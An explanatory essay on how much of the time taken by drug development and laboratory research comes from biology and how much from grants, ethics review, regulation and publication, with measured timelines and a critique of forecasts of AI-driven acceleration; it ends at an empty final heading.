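# Delays imposed by nature and delays imposed by institutions in research timelines

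## What makes a delay natural or institutional, and how to tell

A new drug, alloy or crop variety usually takes years to get from a promising laboratory result to ordinary use. Some of that time is needed for physical and biological processes, such as cells dividing, metals weakening under load and plants ripening. Researchers spend the rest waiting for grants, ethics committees, contracts, volunteers and regulators. Anyone who wants results sooner needs to distinguish the two kinds of delay, because a better rule or a bigger budget will shorten only some of these waits.

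Artificial intelligence has prompted debate about which delays are natural and which are institutional. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, estimated about a year from start to finish for a drug that works really well. Ruxandra Teslo objected in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that recruitment, regulation and slow-moving diseases determine how long a trial takes, however good the drug is. In *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (2026), David Pearlman attributes the delay to the body, where a drug still has to work no matter how quickly someone designed it.

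### The stages of a drug's development

Medicines go through a standard series of stages. Researchers find a candidate compound in the laboratory and test it, usually in animals, to learn whether it is poisonous and what dose people might tolerate. In the United States, the company developing the drug (the sponsor) next files an Investigational New Drug application, or IND, with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The IND contains the animal data, manufacturing information and the trial plan, and the agency has 30 days to review it. Trials in people follow in three phases. The table below roughly follows the description of these phases in *Step 3*, an FDA guide for patients, except for the last row, which comes from *FDA drug review times reflective of 4 key features, GAO finds* (Zachary Brennan, 2020).

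| Stage | Main purpose | Participants | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | 20 to 100 | Several months |
| Phase 2 | Gather more safety data and prepare the design of phase 3 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years |
| Phase 3 | Show whether the drug benefits a specific group of patients; catch rarer side effects | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years |
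| Review | The FDA decides whether the company may sell the drug | None | 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs |

A trial's endpoint is the outcome that researchers measure to decide whether the treatment works. The University of North Carolina's glossary entry *Endpoint* adds that researchers define it precisely and analyse it to answer a particular question. Enrolment time runs from the first participant entering the trial to the last. Follow-up time is how long researchers must observe each participant before they can measure the endpoint. A trial that enrols for 24 months and follows everyone for 12 collects data for 36 months, because the last person to join still needs 12 months of follow-up.

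### Three kinds of delay and a test for them

A natural delay is the time a physical or biological process needs before researchers can make the required observation, regardless of money, staff or rules. A microbiologist who needs to count bacterial colonies must wait for the bacteria to divide, and hiring a second microbiologist would not shorten the wait.

An institutional delay comes from rules, reviews, contracts, funding or organisation, and a different arrangement could shorten it. One example is the 30 days the FDA has to review an investigational new drug application (IND). In Australia, as Teslo describes, most early trials can start once an ethics committee has approved them, and the sponsor only has to notify the regulator.

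Capacity-limited delay arises because people, sites, equipment or money are scarce. Adding more of the scarce resource would shorten the delay without any change of rules. If a trial needs 1,000 patients and each hospital finds five a month, ten hospitals will take 20 months to fill the trial, while 20 hospitals will take 10 months.

Amodei makes a similar distinction between the "speed of the outside world" and "constraints from humans", but his outside world includes anything that involves communicating with people. Under the definitions here, those delays would mostly count as institutional or as a shortage of staff.

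A wait can be classified by whether the end date would move if a rule were removed or a scarce resource became plentiful. The comparison must keep the same research question and the same evidence standard, meaning the kind and amount of proof that a regulator, customer or standards body requires before anyone may use the product. If removing the rule would move the end date, the rule imposed that part of the delay. If adding hospitals to a study would move it, the cause was a shortage of capacity. Any time that would remain without rules or shortages is a natural delay.

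Holding the research question fixed matters because almost any delay would otherwise look removable. A company could always ask something easier, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure after eight weeks instead of whether it prevents strokes over five years. An institutional delay, such as one caused by a shortage of hospitals, can also become a natural one. Extra hospitals speed up enrolment only while there are patients left to find. A trial for a very rare disease could enlist every suitable hospital in the world and still have to wait for new cases to occur.

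### Waits with more than one cause

The length of a clinical trial is among the things researchers decide before it begins, according to the FDA's guide for patients. Once they have decided to follow every participant for five years to see whether a drug prevents strokes, though, the delay looks natural, because no reform or amount of money will produce the five-year result in three years. Welsh, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Age of Data at the Time of Publication of Contemporary Clinical Trials*, accordingly list the follow-up period among a trial's "fixed constraints" and contrast it with enrolment and publication, which they call modifiable.

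Both descriptions are right, but at different times. The company chooses the five-year length when it writes the trial plan, though the regulator's evidence standard may leave it little room to choose otherwise. After the plan is settled, biology determines the wait. If the regulator accepted a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that researchers can read sooner and that stands in for the outcome patients care about, the same company might have its answer in months.

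A delay that looks biological can be partly due to a shortage of participants. Some trials have to run until enough people have had the event being studied for the statistics to be convincing. If 2% of participants have a stroke each year and the analysis needs 200 strokes, a trial with 2,000 participants will take five years and one with 5,000 will take two. The smaller trial takes three years longer only because it has fewer participants. But a side effect that takes four years to develop will not appear in a two-year trial, however many people take the drug.

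Regulators also decide how many trials a company needs. According to the FDA's guide, a developer must have adequate data from two large controlled trials before applying to sell a drug. In its 2026 list of reforms, the FDA describes revised draft guidance on when a single rigorous trial, with confirmatory evidence, may be enough. Follow-up in a second trial takes time for the same biological reasons as in the first, but the agency decides whether a second trial is needed.

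Nature's share of a delay also changes as methods improve. Animal experiments can take months or more, and Amodei expects researchers to learn some of the same things from cells in a dish. The FDA has started to accommodate such methods. In September 2026, it issued a rule to replace references to animal testing in its regulations with the broader term "nonclinical", without changing its evidence standards. A nature-imposed delay therefore always depends on the methods available at the time. Amodei argues more generally that people may eventually invent ways around limits that are hard in the short run.

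### Critical path and slack

Even a delay with one obvious cause may not postpone a project's end date. Most projects run several tasks at once, and the end date depends on the slowest chain of dependent steps, called the critical path. *Ten Best Practices*, from the US Government Accountability Office's 2015 scheduling guide, defines it as the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities. A task's slack, or total float, is how long it can slip before the end date moves. Only shortening a step on the critical path brings the end date forward.

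Suppose a company must finish two tasks before it gives a new drug to its first volunteer, and it starts both on the same day. An animal study takes 12 months for purely biological reasons, and negotiating contracts with hospitals takes 10 months for purely institutional ones.

| What the company removes | Wait before the first dose | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 months | None |
| The contract negotiations | 12 months | None |
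| The animal study | 10 months | 2 months |
| Both | None | 12 months |

The contracts have two months of slack, so abolishing the ten months of negotiation would save no time. Replacing the animal study with an instant computer model would save only two months, because the negotiations would then hold up the first dose. Together, these separate savings come to 2 months out of 12. The other ten months are due to both tasks jointly, and there is no correct way to divide them. If the company had done the tasks one after the other, the wait would have been 22 months, removing either task would have saved its full length, and the shares of the delay attributed to each would have added up to 100%, as most people expect.

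The shares of a delay attributed to different causes can also add up to more than 100%. The stroke trial lasts five years because strokes accumulate slowly and because the regulator wants to see them counted. Removing either condition would eliminate nearly all of the five years, so each is responsible for almost the whole wait. The removal test avoids counting those years twice by holding the evidence standard fixed, but it therefore attributes to nature time that a regulator might be able to cut. A claim such as "40% of the delay is regulatory" means little until the person making it explains what stays in place when the regulation is removed.

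### Evidence for dividing up the time

Nobody can rerun a finished project with one rule removed, so researchers estimate the delay a rule causes indirectly. The most common method is a time account, which records how long each part of a completed project took. Welsh and colleagues did this for 341 randomised trials that six leading medical journals published in 2015. The median enrolment time was 26.2 months, and the median time from the end of data collection to publication was 14.8 months. Follow-up was often shorter, lasting a year or less in about 61% of the trials.

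The same researchers calculated how old the data were at publication, counting from the midpoint of data collection. The median was 30.6 months for trials with a follow-up of a month or less and 40.1 months for trials with more than a year of follow-up. Even trials with hardly any biological waiting for each participant therefore reported data about two and a half years old. The gap between the two groups understates how much long follow-up delays results, though, because counting from the midpoint halves the effect of each extra month of observation. Welsh and colleagues found 0.6 days of data age for each added day of follow-up, which is close to the half day that their definition alone would produce.

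Welsh and colleagues drew their trials from six prestigious journals, which publish an unusual selection, and started timing at the first participant, which leaves out the months spent on funding, ethics approval and contracts. More fundamentally, in any account of this kind, the length of a stage doesn't show whether it could have been shorter. Welsh and colleagues call enrolment modifiable, but they did not test how much sooner a trial would have ended with more hospitals. They also point out that teams could do some of the work between data collection and publication while the trial is still running, so part of the 14.8 months could have been avoided.

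Comparing the same work in a country that has a rule and one that doesn't comes closer to the removal test. Karim Mikhail, the acting head of the FDA's centre for biological products, writes in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that phase 1 trials that may take up to two years in the United States finish in nine months in China. He gives no source, and he compares an upper limit for the United States with what looks like a typical figure for China. Teslo estimates that Australian sites can begin dosing patients about twice as fast as American ones, but bases this on informal interviews with industry leaders.

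Even with better data, it would be hard to tell how much of the difference in speed between countries comes from their rules, because countries also differ in wages, in how their hospitals work and in how many patients will volunteer. Companies choose where to run each trial, so a firm with a simple, low-risk drug may pick a faster country even though its trial might have been quick anywhere.

Emergencies and reforms offer a third way to tell, because a government removes or rearranges a step and observers can see whether the end date moves. Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19, which won approval in nine months. But in an emergency, money, political attention and the supply of volunteers can change along with the rules, so it is hard to tell which change saved the time.

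Reforms in ordinary times change fewer things at once, but estimates of their effects often come from the people who designed them. The FDA says companies can save 6 to 12 months of development time by submitting only the manufacturing data that a first trial in people requires. This is a projection, and the full saving applies only where manufacturing work is on the critical path. A company whose animal study takes longer than its manufacturing preparations will save less, perhaps nothing.

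The agency's Expedited IND Pilot tests the idea more directly. The FDA plans to review parts of an application as sponsors complete them, and the 30-day clock will start only when the last part arrives. Meanwhile, research institutions can begin ethics review and negotiate contracts, so that sites get ready, in Mikhail's words, "in parallel rather than in queue". Applications to take part closed on 30 October 2026, too recently for any results. When results come, the FDA will have to allow for the possibility that the sponsors that applied were better prepared than those that didn't.

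## A university laboratory project: grants, ethics approval, experiments and publication

Much biomedical research happens in university laboratories, years before any company files an IND. The researchers seldom need a drug regulator's permission, but they need funding and, if they study patients, approval from an ethics committee. They usually also want a journal to publish the result. Suppose a team wants to use patients' blood to find out how a type of immune cell changes after an infection. On 5 February it applies to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of medical research in the United States, for an R01, a common grant for projects that researchers propose themselves.

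### Waiting for the grant

NIH takes applications in three cycles a year. According to a handout from ARO (2020), a society of hearing researchers, if a new R01 application is submitted in February, reviewers assess it in June or July and an advisory council considers it in August or October. The project can start in September or December at the earliest, so the calendar alone imposes a wait of seven to ten months.

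The wait is often longer in practice. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, a project usually starts 10 to 12 months after the application is submitted, but the wait can be as long as 20 months, according to the institute's *Where to Check in an Opportunity for the Earliest Start Date*. The budget calendar accounts for some of the longest waits. NIAID's *Timelines for Assignment, Review, & Funding* explained in 2017 that the institute funds applications in order of score and that some applicants have to wait until near the end of the fiscal year. These figures exclude the several months a team spends planning and writing its application.

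This delay is entirely institutional, and NIH staff use some of it for checks. *Why Does It Take Time After Advisory Council* (NIH, 2026) says that once the council has met, staff look for financial conflicts of interest, overlap with the applicant's other grants and breaches of the rules on human and animal research. They also balance the new awards against the projects NIH already funds.

A team whose application fails can revise and resubmit it. Reviewers' written comments arrive within 30 days of their meeting, according to NIAID's *Timeline for Assignment, Review, and Council*. For our February applicants that is usually too late for the July resubmission deadline, so they aim for 5 November and can start the project the following July. The failure delays their start by seven to ten months. Waiting for the formal rejection would delay them much longer, because NIH generally sends it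 about 14 months after the council date. NIAID suggests that applicants consider revising straight away.

The gap between grant deadlines is due to scheduling. In an older article, *Reviewing Peer Review*, Agres described an NIH pilot that would let first-time investigators resubmit four months sooner.

How often teams have to resubmit depends partly on money. In the 2025 fiscal year, only 17% of applicants for research grants received an NIH award, the lowest rate in 30 years, according to figures from the coalition United for Medical Research quoted by the Association of American Universities (AAU). If every attempt had a 17% chance, only 31% of teams would have a grant after two tries. This part of the delay is capacity-limited, but the shortage of grants also had an institutional cause. NIH spent its whole research budget that year, and AAU attributes the drop in grantees to NIH funding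 more projects in full at the start instead of year by year.

A government shutdown lengthened the waits further. Reed (2025), in *Emergency Modifications to NIH Peer Review*, counted more than 370 review meetings that NIH cancelled between 1 October and 14 November 2025, at which reviewers would have considered more than 24,000 applications. According to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), NIH had made 54% fewer competitive awards by the end of March 2026 than by the same point in the 2024 fiscal year, but the shortfall was only 2% by the end of September. Most of the awards missing in March were therefore only delayed, and a closure of about six weeks, followed by a slow restart, had held some of them up for months.

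### Funding waits that stop work

During a ten-month wait for a grant, a laboratory with another grant can continue its earlier projects, so only the new study is delayed. It can also collect preliminary data, or sometimes begin the new study with its own money, subject to NIH's rules on costs incurred before an award. A researcher with a new laboratory and no other grant may be idle for the whole ten months.

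Waits do the most damage when a grant runs out before its replacement arrives. The AAMC links the late awards of the past two years to interrupted experiments and clinical trials and to staff cuts. A funding gap can delay research for longer than the gap itself lasts, because a laboratory that has let a trained technician go must find and train another before work resumes. NIH's published timelines run from application to award, so they don't show whether a laboratory was idle during the wait.

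Researchers can also have money, staff and equipment but be unable to start because they are waiting for permission. Fortune (2023) reported that when the Covid-19 lockdowns began, scientists were waiting to hear whether they could redirect their federal grants to work on the virus. The economist Tyler Cowen and the businessman Patrick Collison set up Fast Grants in response and raised more than $50 million for it.

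Fast Grants removed most of the wait for funding. Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* reports that scientists could complete the application in half an hour or less. Reviewers aimed to decide within 48 hours. Grants ranged from $10,000 to $500,000, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*, and went only to work that could help with the pandemic within six months. A later round gave reviewers more than 48 hours.

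In Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), Cowen reports that when the founders later surveyed recipients, 32% said the money had sped up their work by "a few months", roughly as expected if funding had been on the critical path. But 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant. A record of how long completed projects took would miss that effect because it leaves out studies that were never carried out. Recipients have some reason to praise a grant, though, and the emergency made a quick decision unusually valuable. The survey doesn't show how much time a 48-hour decision would save our immune-cell team, particularly if it already had other work to do.

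### Ethics approval

Before it takes blood from patients, the team needs approval from an ethics committee, known in the United States as an institutional review board. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) puts the average time for this at between 50 and 138 days. Both numbers come from *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* (Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues, 2020), which followed 66 hospitals in 18 countries as they sought approval for the same observational study of brain injuries. The median was 50 days for hospitals that applied to a local committee and 138 days for those that applied first to a central one.

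The two figures are medians for two groups, and the full range was far wider. Approval took one day at the fastest centres, in Serbia and Romania, and 535 days at a centre in the United Kingdom. The median for all hospitals was 114 days.

Every committee received the same study plan, which makes this better evidence than most comparisons between countries. In five countries, a single central approval covered every hospital, and the median wait was 98 days. In four others, each additional hospital needed a second full review by its own committee, and the median wait was 189 days. Repeating the review may add about three months, although committees in the two groups of countries could also differ in workload and habits.

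The committees rejected none of the applications, but the review may still have been useful. Several committees asked about patients' consent, blood samples, MRI scans and the security of personal data, and a committee could require changes before approving an application. The study can't show whether 189 days of review protected patients any better than 98.

Ethics approval may not delay our team's project. If the team applies to the committee while NIH is still considering the grant, a 114-day review can finish months before the money arrives. The same review would postpone the first blood sample by almost four months if the team waited for the money before applying.

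### From experiment to published paper

Hebenstreit and colleagues divide a biomedical project into nine tasks, which begin with a study of the existing literature, end with publication and don't include raising money. They asked eight researchers, each of whom had led or coordinated a study in a prominent journal such as *Nature* or *Immunity*, how long each task had taken. The projects lasted from 36 to 118 months, with an average of 72.

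| Task | Average months | Share of project |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge synthesis (reading and assessing earlier work) | 2.9 | 4% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 3.8 | 5% |
| Experiment design | 4.6 | 6% |
| Ethics approval and permits | 2.3 | 3% |
| Experiment execution | 19.9 | 27% |
| Data analysis | 12.4 | 17% |
| Interpretation of results | 5.9 | 8% |
| Manuscript preparation | 7.1 | 10% |
| Publication process | 13.6 | 19% |

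Eight projects are too few to give reliable averages for biomedicine, and all eight were published in selective journals. The researchers also estimated the durations from memory. The questionnaire required the nine durations to add up to the length of the whole project, so two tasks that ran at the same time could not both be recorded at full length. Two researchers entered zero for ethics approval, which might mean that their projects needed none or that the approval process overlapped with another task.

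Only part of the time spent on experiments is a natural delay. One respondent had to look for an effect three months after an intervention, and no amount of equipment would bring that observation forward. Another said that taking blood samples from 200 people was a fundamental limit on speed. Taking a sample safely needs a certain time, but extra nurses could see several participants at once, so under the removal test at least part of that wait would probably be capacity-limited. A third described spending 12 months trying to optimise the wrong thing. Better planning might have saved the year, though the respondent doubted whether an AI with human-level judgement would have avoided the mistake.

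Publication took longer than any task except the experiments. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite several measures of the delay, which cover different and partly overlapping intervals:

| Interval | Reported time | Original source |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint (a draft that authors post publicly before peer review) to journal publication | 199 days on average | Manganaro (2024) |
| Submission to publication | 91 to 639 days, depending on the journal | Andersen, Fonnes and Rosenberg (2021) |
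| Peer review | 17 weeks | Huisman and Smits (2017) |
| A reviewer's work on one review | About 6 hours | Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) |

Even with several reviewers and more than one round, six hours per review is a tiny part of 17 weeks. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026), which proposes replacing journals with an open archive, attributes much of the rest to editors searching for referees, referees putting the work off, successive rounds of revision, and a production queue. A different arrangement could remove some of these delays, but a new archive would still face the shortage of willing referees because it would need people to read the papers.

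The 13.6 months can also include laboratory work. If a referee asks for another experiment, the cells take as long to grow as they did the first time, but whether the experiment is required depends on the journal's standard of proof. One respondent pointed out that revisions fitted into more than one of the survey's categories, so some of this work may appear under publication and some under data analysis.

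Whether publication delays science depends on who is waiting. Our team can post a preprint and start its next experiment on the day it finishes writing. Fast Grants made preprints a condition of funding, so other scientists didn't have to wait for the journals. A doctoral student who needs an accepted paper to graduate must still wait for a journal's decision, and *Publishing Without Journals* also mentions job and grant applications that depend on the date of acceptance.

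### A forecast of the same project with AI

Hebenstreit and colleagues used this division into tasks to estimate how much general-purpose AI, such as large language models, might shorten a project. They collected 20 acceleration factors from 16 publications in a search that ended in March 2025. An acceleration factor is the number by which AI or automation divides a task's duration, so a factor of 2 halves it. Eight of the factors were for cognitive work and 12 for physical laboratory work.

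Five of the cognitive factors lay between 1.3 and 3. In one experiment, access to ChatGPT cut the time for professional writing tasks by 40%, a factor of 1.7. The other three were above 100. PaperQA2, an AI system that searches and summarises scientific papers, wrote Wikipedia-style articles in 8 minutes, compared with the 10 to 40 hours that human editors report needing. The physical factors also varied widely. One robotic system made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120. Another ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as a person who needs half a day for each.

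The large speedups come mostly from single tasks in favourable conditions, and a few are projections. The second robot gained much of its speed by handling 16 samples in parallel, and a laboratory could have got part of that gain by hiring more chemists. A large gain on one task may also shorten a whole project by much less. Emerald Cloud Lab, which runs experiments for remote customers, claims to produce data 90 times as fast, in a day instead of three months, but to cut the time to publication only by about half, from 1.96 years to one.

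From these reports Hebenstreit and colleagues chose two scenarios. For current AI they assumed a factor of 2 for all work. For a far more capable future AI they assumed 100 for cognitive tasks and 25 for physical ones. They then applied a simple formula:

Total time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + non-compressible time

The natural delay in the model is non-compressible time, which comes only from biology. In one hypothetical 36-month project, about the length of a doctorate, cognitive work takes 24 months, physical work 9 months and biological waiting 3 months.

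| Scenario | Cognitive work | Physical work | Biological waiting | Total | Biology's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 months | 9 months | 3 months | 36 months | 8% |
| Factor of 2 for both | 12 months | 4.5 months | 3 months | 19.5 months | 15% |
| Factors of 100 and 25 | 0.24 months | 0.36 months | 3 months | 3.6 months | 83% |

In the last row the project runs ten times as fast, and further speedups would save little time. Raising the cognitive factor from 100 to 200 would save less than four days, and even infinitely fast people and robots would need the three months of biological time. The total therefore depends mostly on how much biological time is assumed. If 9 of the 12 laboratory months were biological instead of 3, the project would take about 9.4 months with the same factors, and the speedup would be less than fourfold.

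The formula also adds up task durations as if tasks always followed one another. Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect the time teams save by working in parallel to roughly offset the idle periods the formula omits. They offer no measurements to support this.

The eight researchers surveyed doubted the largest factors for the core of scientific work. All seven who answered the question on experiment design thought a factor of 100 was too high, and seven of eight thought the same for generating hypotheses. Seven of eight also thought a factor of 25 was too high for carrying out experiments. When they rated 12 possible limits on acceleration, all eight considered the scientific community's ability to absorb new findings at least a moderate one. Four rated biological and physical time limits as major or crucial, and four gave the same rating to the time institutions need to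 adapt. The sample was small, and one respondent advised against giving the predictions much weight, so the results are informed opinion and can't be used to test the forecast.

### Why the forecast understates institutional time

Hebenstreit and colleagues class only one of the nine tasks, carrying out experiments, as physical. They class the other eight as cognitive, including ethics approval and publication, so the formula divides the time for both by 100. In the survey, these two tasks took 15.9 of the average project's 72.4 months (22%). Under the formula, they would take about five days. An ethics review of 138 days would take 33 hours, and the 199 days from preprint to publication would become two days.

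An AI system might well read a study plan or a manuscript that quickly. But researchers would still wait for a committee that meets once a month, and an author with a finished revision would still wait for the editor. The formula has no separate term for this waiting time. Biology accounts for 83% of the total in the example partly because it is the only delay the formula holds fixed.

Hebenstreit and colleagues warn in their discussion that ethics review and publication may not readily adapt to new technology. Only for these two tasks, their questionnaire described the factor of 100 as "assuming institutional processes also adapt". Respondents also had to imagine that committees, referees and editors all had powerful AI and were trying to delegate work to it. Under those conditions, six of the seven who answered judged a factor of 100 for ethics approval plausible or even too low, and five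 of eight said so for publication. These answers assume that institutions have already reformed. Even so, one respondent objected that AI could not change the speed of peer review or of co-authors' replies.

If institutions don't adapt, faster writing could lengthen their queues. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) argues that as manuscripts become easier to produce, expert attention and careful checking become the scarce resources in publishing. Grant reviewers already face a heavier load, although NIH doesn't attribute it to AI. According to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), the agency had more than 35,000 applications under review for its January 2027 council, against a previous record of 33,640. To keep up, the whole committee at most review meetings will discuss only 30 to 35% of applications instead of about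 half, though three reviewers will still assess every application in writing.

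## An ordinary new drug: from first human dose to approval

A successful new drug usually takes eight to ten years to get from the first human dose to approval. Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, measured this time for 405 drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2020. The median was 8.3 years and stayed about the same throughout the decade, though some drugs took more than 20 years.

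### What the fastest and slowest drugs had in common

The fastest drug, the lung cancer treatment osimertinib, took 984 days. It received accelerated approval, which lets the FDA rely on a surrogate endpoint and ask for confirming trials once the drug is on sale. The company therefore left part of the proof until after that approval, and full approval came in March 2017, just over four years after the first trial began.

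Elexacaftor, a drug for the inherited disease cystic fibrosis, took 1,043 days without accelerated approval. Its maker, Vertex, already sold three other cystic fibrosis drugs, each of which had taken more than 2,000 days. The disease was the same, so biology probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Brown and colleagues credit the company's experience and its reduced uncertainty about regulation. But the drugs also differed, and a drug with a larger effect needs fewer patients to prove that it works.

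Brown and colleagues then estimated how much total development time varied with each feature of a drug's path through the FDA, holding the other features constant. A typical drug took 9.1 years in this model.

| Feature | Difference in development time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | 3.0 years shorter | 1.5 to 4.5 years |
| Breakthrough designation (closer FDA help for drugs with promising early results) | 1.3 years shorter | 0 to 2.6 years |
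| Orphan designation (drugs for rare diseases) | 1.5 years longer | 0.4 to 2.6 years |
| More than one review cycle (the FDA did not approve the first application) | 1.8 years longer | 0.4 to 3.2 years |

Accelerated approval changes the evidence standard, so the company answers a question that takes less time. The three years in the first row are therefore not all red tape. Accelerated approval also goes to an unusual group of drugs. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* covers 32 accelerated approvals from 2009 to 2018, and 27 of them were for cancers and blood diseases.

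Priority review, the FDA's six-month track, shortened the review by 103 days. Brown and colleagues found no significant link between priority review and total development time, but suggest that their analysis may have been too small to detect one. A saving of 103 days is only about 3% of a nine-year project and could easily be obscured by the much larger differences between drugs. Companies have still paid $100 million or more for a transferable voucher that entitles the holder to priority review, or nearly $1 million for each day saved.

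### Newer figures from a company that sells trial services

More recently, the research institute of IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials for drug makers, put the median time from the start of phase 1 to approval at 10 years in 2025. IQVIA sells services meant to speed up enrolment and shorten the gaps between trials, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to slow enrolment and long gaps.

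*Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an IQVIA executive in Applied Clinical Trials, compares 2026 with 2024 and gives the enrolment figures below. The last row shows inter-trial intervals, the time between the end of one trial of a drug and the start of the next. Roland's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) put these at 17 months for a whole development programme, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports an increase of three months.

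| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of phase 1 to approval | 8.9 years | 10 years |
| Enrolment time per trial | 14.9 months | 16.3 months |
| Inter-trial intervals, whole programme | About 17 months | About 20 months |

A drug approved in 2025 after ten years of development entered its first trial in about 2015, and the median depends heavily on which drugs happen to finish in a given year. The jump from 8.9 to 10 years therefore doesn't mean that trials became a year slower in 2025.

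IQVIA also revises its past figures. Its 2025 edition put development time for 2024 at 9.3 years and enrolment at 15.9 months. The rise in enrolment time to 16.3 months would be less than half a month if measured from that 15.9-month figure.

The overall figure also depends on the mix of trials. According to the IQVIA Institute, cancer trials enrolled faster in 2025, but they take much longer than trials in other diseases, and they made up a larger share of the trials that finished enrolling. That shift could raise the overall figure even though cancer trials enrolled faster.

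For similar reasons, the gap between Brown and colleagues' 8.3 years and IQVIA's 10 is poor evidence of a slowdown since the 2010s. Brown and colleagues counted each new active ingredient once, at its first US approval, while IQVIA counts every combination of a drug and a disease.

### Enrolment usually takes longer than follow-up

Enrolment took a median of 26.2 months in the trials that Welsh and colleagues studied, most of which followed participants for a year or less. About a fifth of the trials took more than four years to enrol everyone. The trials had a median of 467 participants and 23 centres, which implies that a typical centre enrolled about 20 participants in total, or fewer than one a month.

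Enrolment in these trials took much longer than IQVIA's 16.3 months, partly because of who ran them. Only about a third had an author who worked for a company, and the others took 566 days longer to enrol, after adjustment for the source of funding. An ordinary drug company trial is probably closer to IQVIA's figure.

The most useful measurements of follow-up come from *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues, 2020), which examined pivotal trials, the main trials that the FDA relies on when it approves a drug. For approvals from 2015 to 2017, the median trial measured its main endpoint after 24 weeks. Twenty years earlier the median was 11 weeks, but the mix of drugs was different. Infections were then the most common target for new drugs, and by 2015 cancer had overtaken them. Even in the later period, only 36% of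 approved uses had a pivotal trial that lasted a year or more.

Many infections clear up or get worse within weeks, so if follow-up set the pace, drugs for infections should be among the quickest to develop. Brown and colleagues found shorter development times for antiviral drugs, but Wong, Mooghali and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times*, did not find shorter times for infectious diseases as a whole. They studied 340 drugs that the FDA approved from 2015 to 2022 and measured the time from the IND to the application for approval.

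| Drugs | Median with an expedited programme | Median without one |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.0 years | 7.2 years |
| Infectious diseases | 8.0 years | 7.7 years |

Only 44 of the drugs were for infections, and their times varied widely, so the comparison can't show that infection drugs take longer to develop than others. It does suggest that a short biological wait doesn't guarantee quick development.

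### Opening the hospitals

A hospital can't enrol anyone until it has signed a contract, obtained ethics approval and prepared its pharmacy and laboratory. Most published measurements of this start-up period are several years old and come from single hospitals.

*Analysis of Paediatric Clinical Trial Characteristics and Activity Over 23 Years* (Arnadottir, Luc and colleagues, 2022) covers 379 trials at a children's hospital in Paris. After ethics approval, trials took an average of 6.3 months to open at the hospital and another 4.3 months to enrol the first child. Trials with a company sponsor opened faster, in 4.6 months, but took almost as long to enrol their first child once open.

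Some of this preparation produced no data, because 16% of the finished trials with enrolment records had enrolled nobody at the hospital. The figure was 24% for those that opened from 2007 onwards. Sponsors had come to seek only a few patients at each site, and four-fifths of these later trials planned to enrol ten children or fewer in Paris.

*Streamlining and cycle time reduction of the startup phase of clinical trials* (Abu-Shaheen, Al Badr and colleagues, 2020) describes a Riyadh hospital's attempt to start clinical trials faster. Getting from a confidentiality agreement to ethics approval originally took an average of 24.8 weeks. The ethics review took 7.5 of those weeks, and the committee met only about every 45 days. The hospital then set deadlines and let the pharmacy, the laboratory and the committee review each trial at the same time. The average fell to 13.5 weeks, but with eight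 trials before the change and five after it, the difference was not statistically significant.

Abu-Shaheen and colleagues cite an official's estimate, from a 2010 workshop report, that a university and a company in the United States take four to seven months to negotiate a contract. They also cite a 2017 study in which ethics approval at one centre took 47 days on average.

These months partly overlap with enrolment time, so adding the two would overstate the total. A trial with 23 centres can start enrolling as soon as the first one opens. Centres that open late have less time to enrol patients, so enrolment takes longer. Much of the start-up delay is therefore already included in IQVIA's 16.3 months, and some of the rest falls in the gaps between trials.

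### Gaps between trials and the final review

Between trials, a company analyses its results, decides whether to continue, plans the next study and prepares hospitals for it. It may also have to raise money or make more of the drug. The IQVIA executive attributes delays in these gaps to late decisions, misaligned resources and teams that aren't ready. Under the removal test, most of this time is institutional or capacity-limited, because a company with money and a complete plan could start the next trial soon after the last one ended. The gaps reached 32 months per programme in 2022, after pandemic disruption, and fell to 17 months by 2024, which suggests that they can shrink without any change in biology.

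Companies hope AI will help with this planning. So far, IQVIA has seen higher phase 1 success rates in AI-enabled programmes at small companies but no gain in overall speed (Roland, 2026, *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*).

The FDA's review comes last. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* gives a median review time of 9.9 months for the decade to 2022. Before 1992 the median was 26.6 months. Congress then allowed the agency to charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. A shortage of reviewers probably caused much of the earlier wait, although the deadlines that came with the fees, and the faster routes to approval that the FDA introduced over the same period, may also have shortened reviews.

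Reviews are longer by other measures. In Wong and colleagues' data, the median time to approval was about a year longer than the median time to application. *Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a report for the US health department, uses an average review time of 16.2 months, which includes the time companies spend answering the FDA's questions and amending their applications. Its averages range from 9.6 months for cancer drugs to 31.7 months for pain and anaesthesia drugs. In Brown and colleagues' model, a failed first application added 829 days to the review.

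### A rough account of ten years

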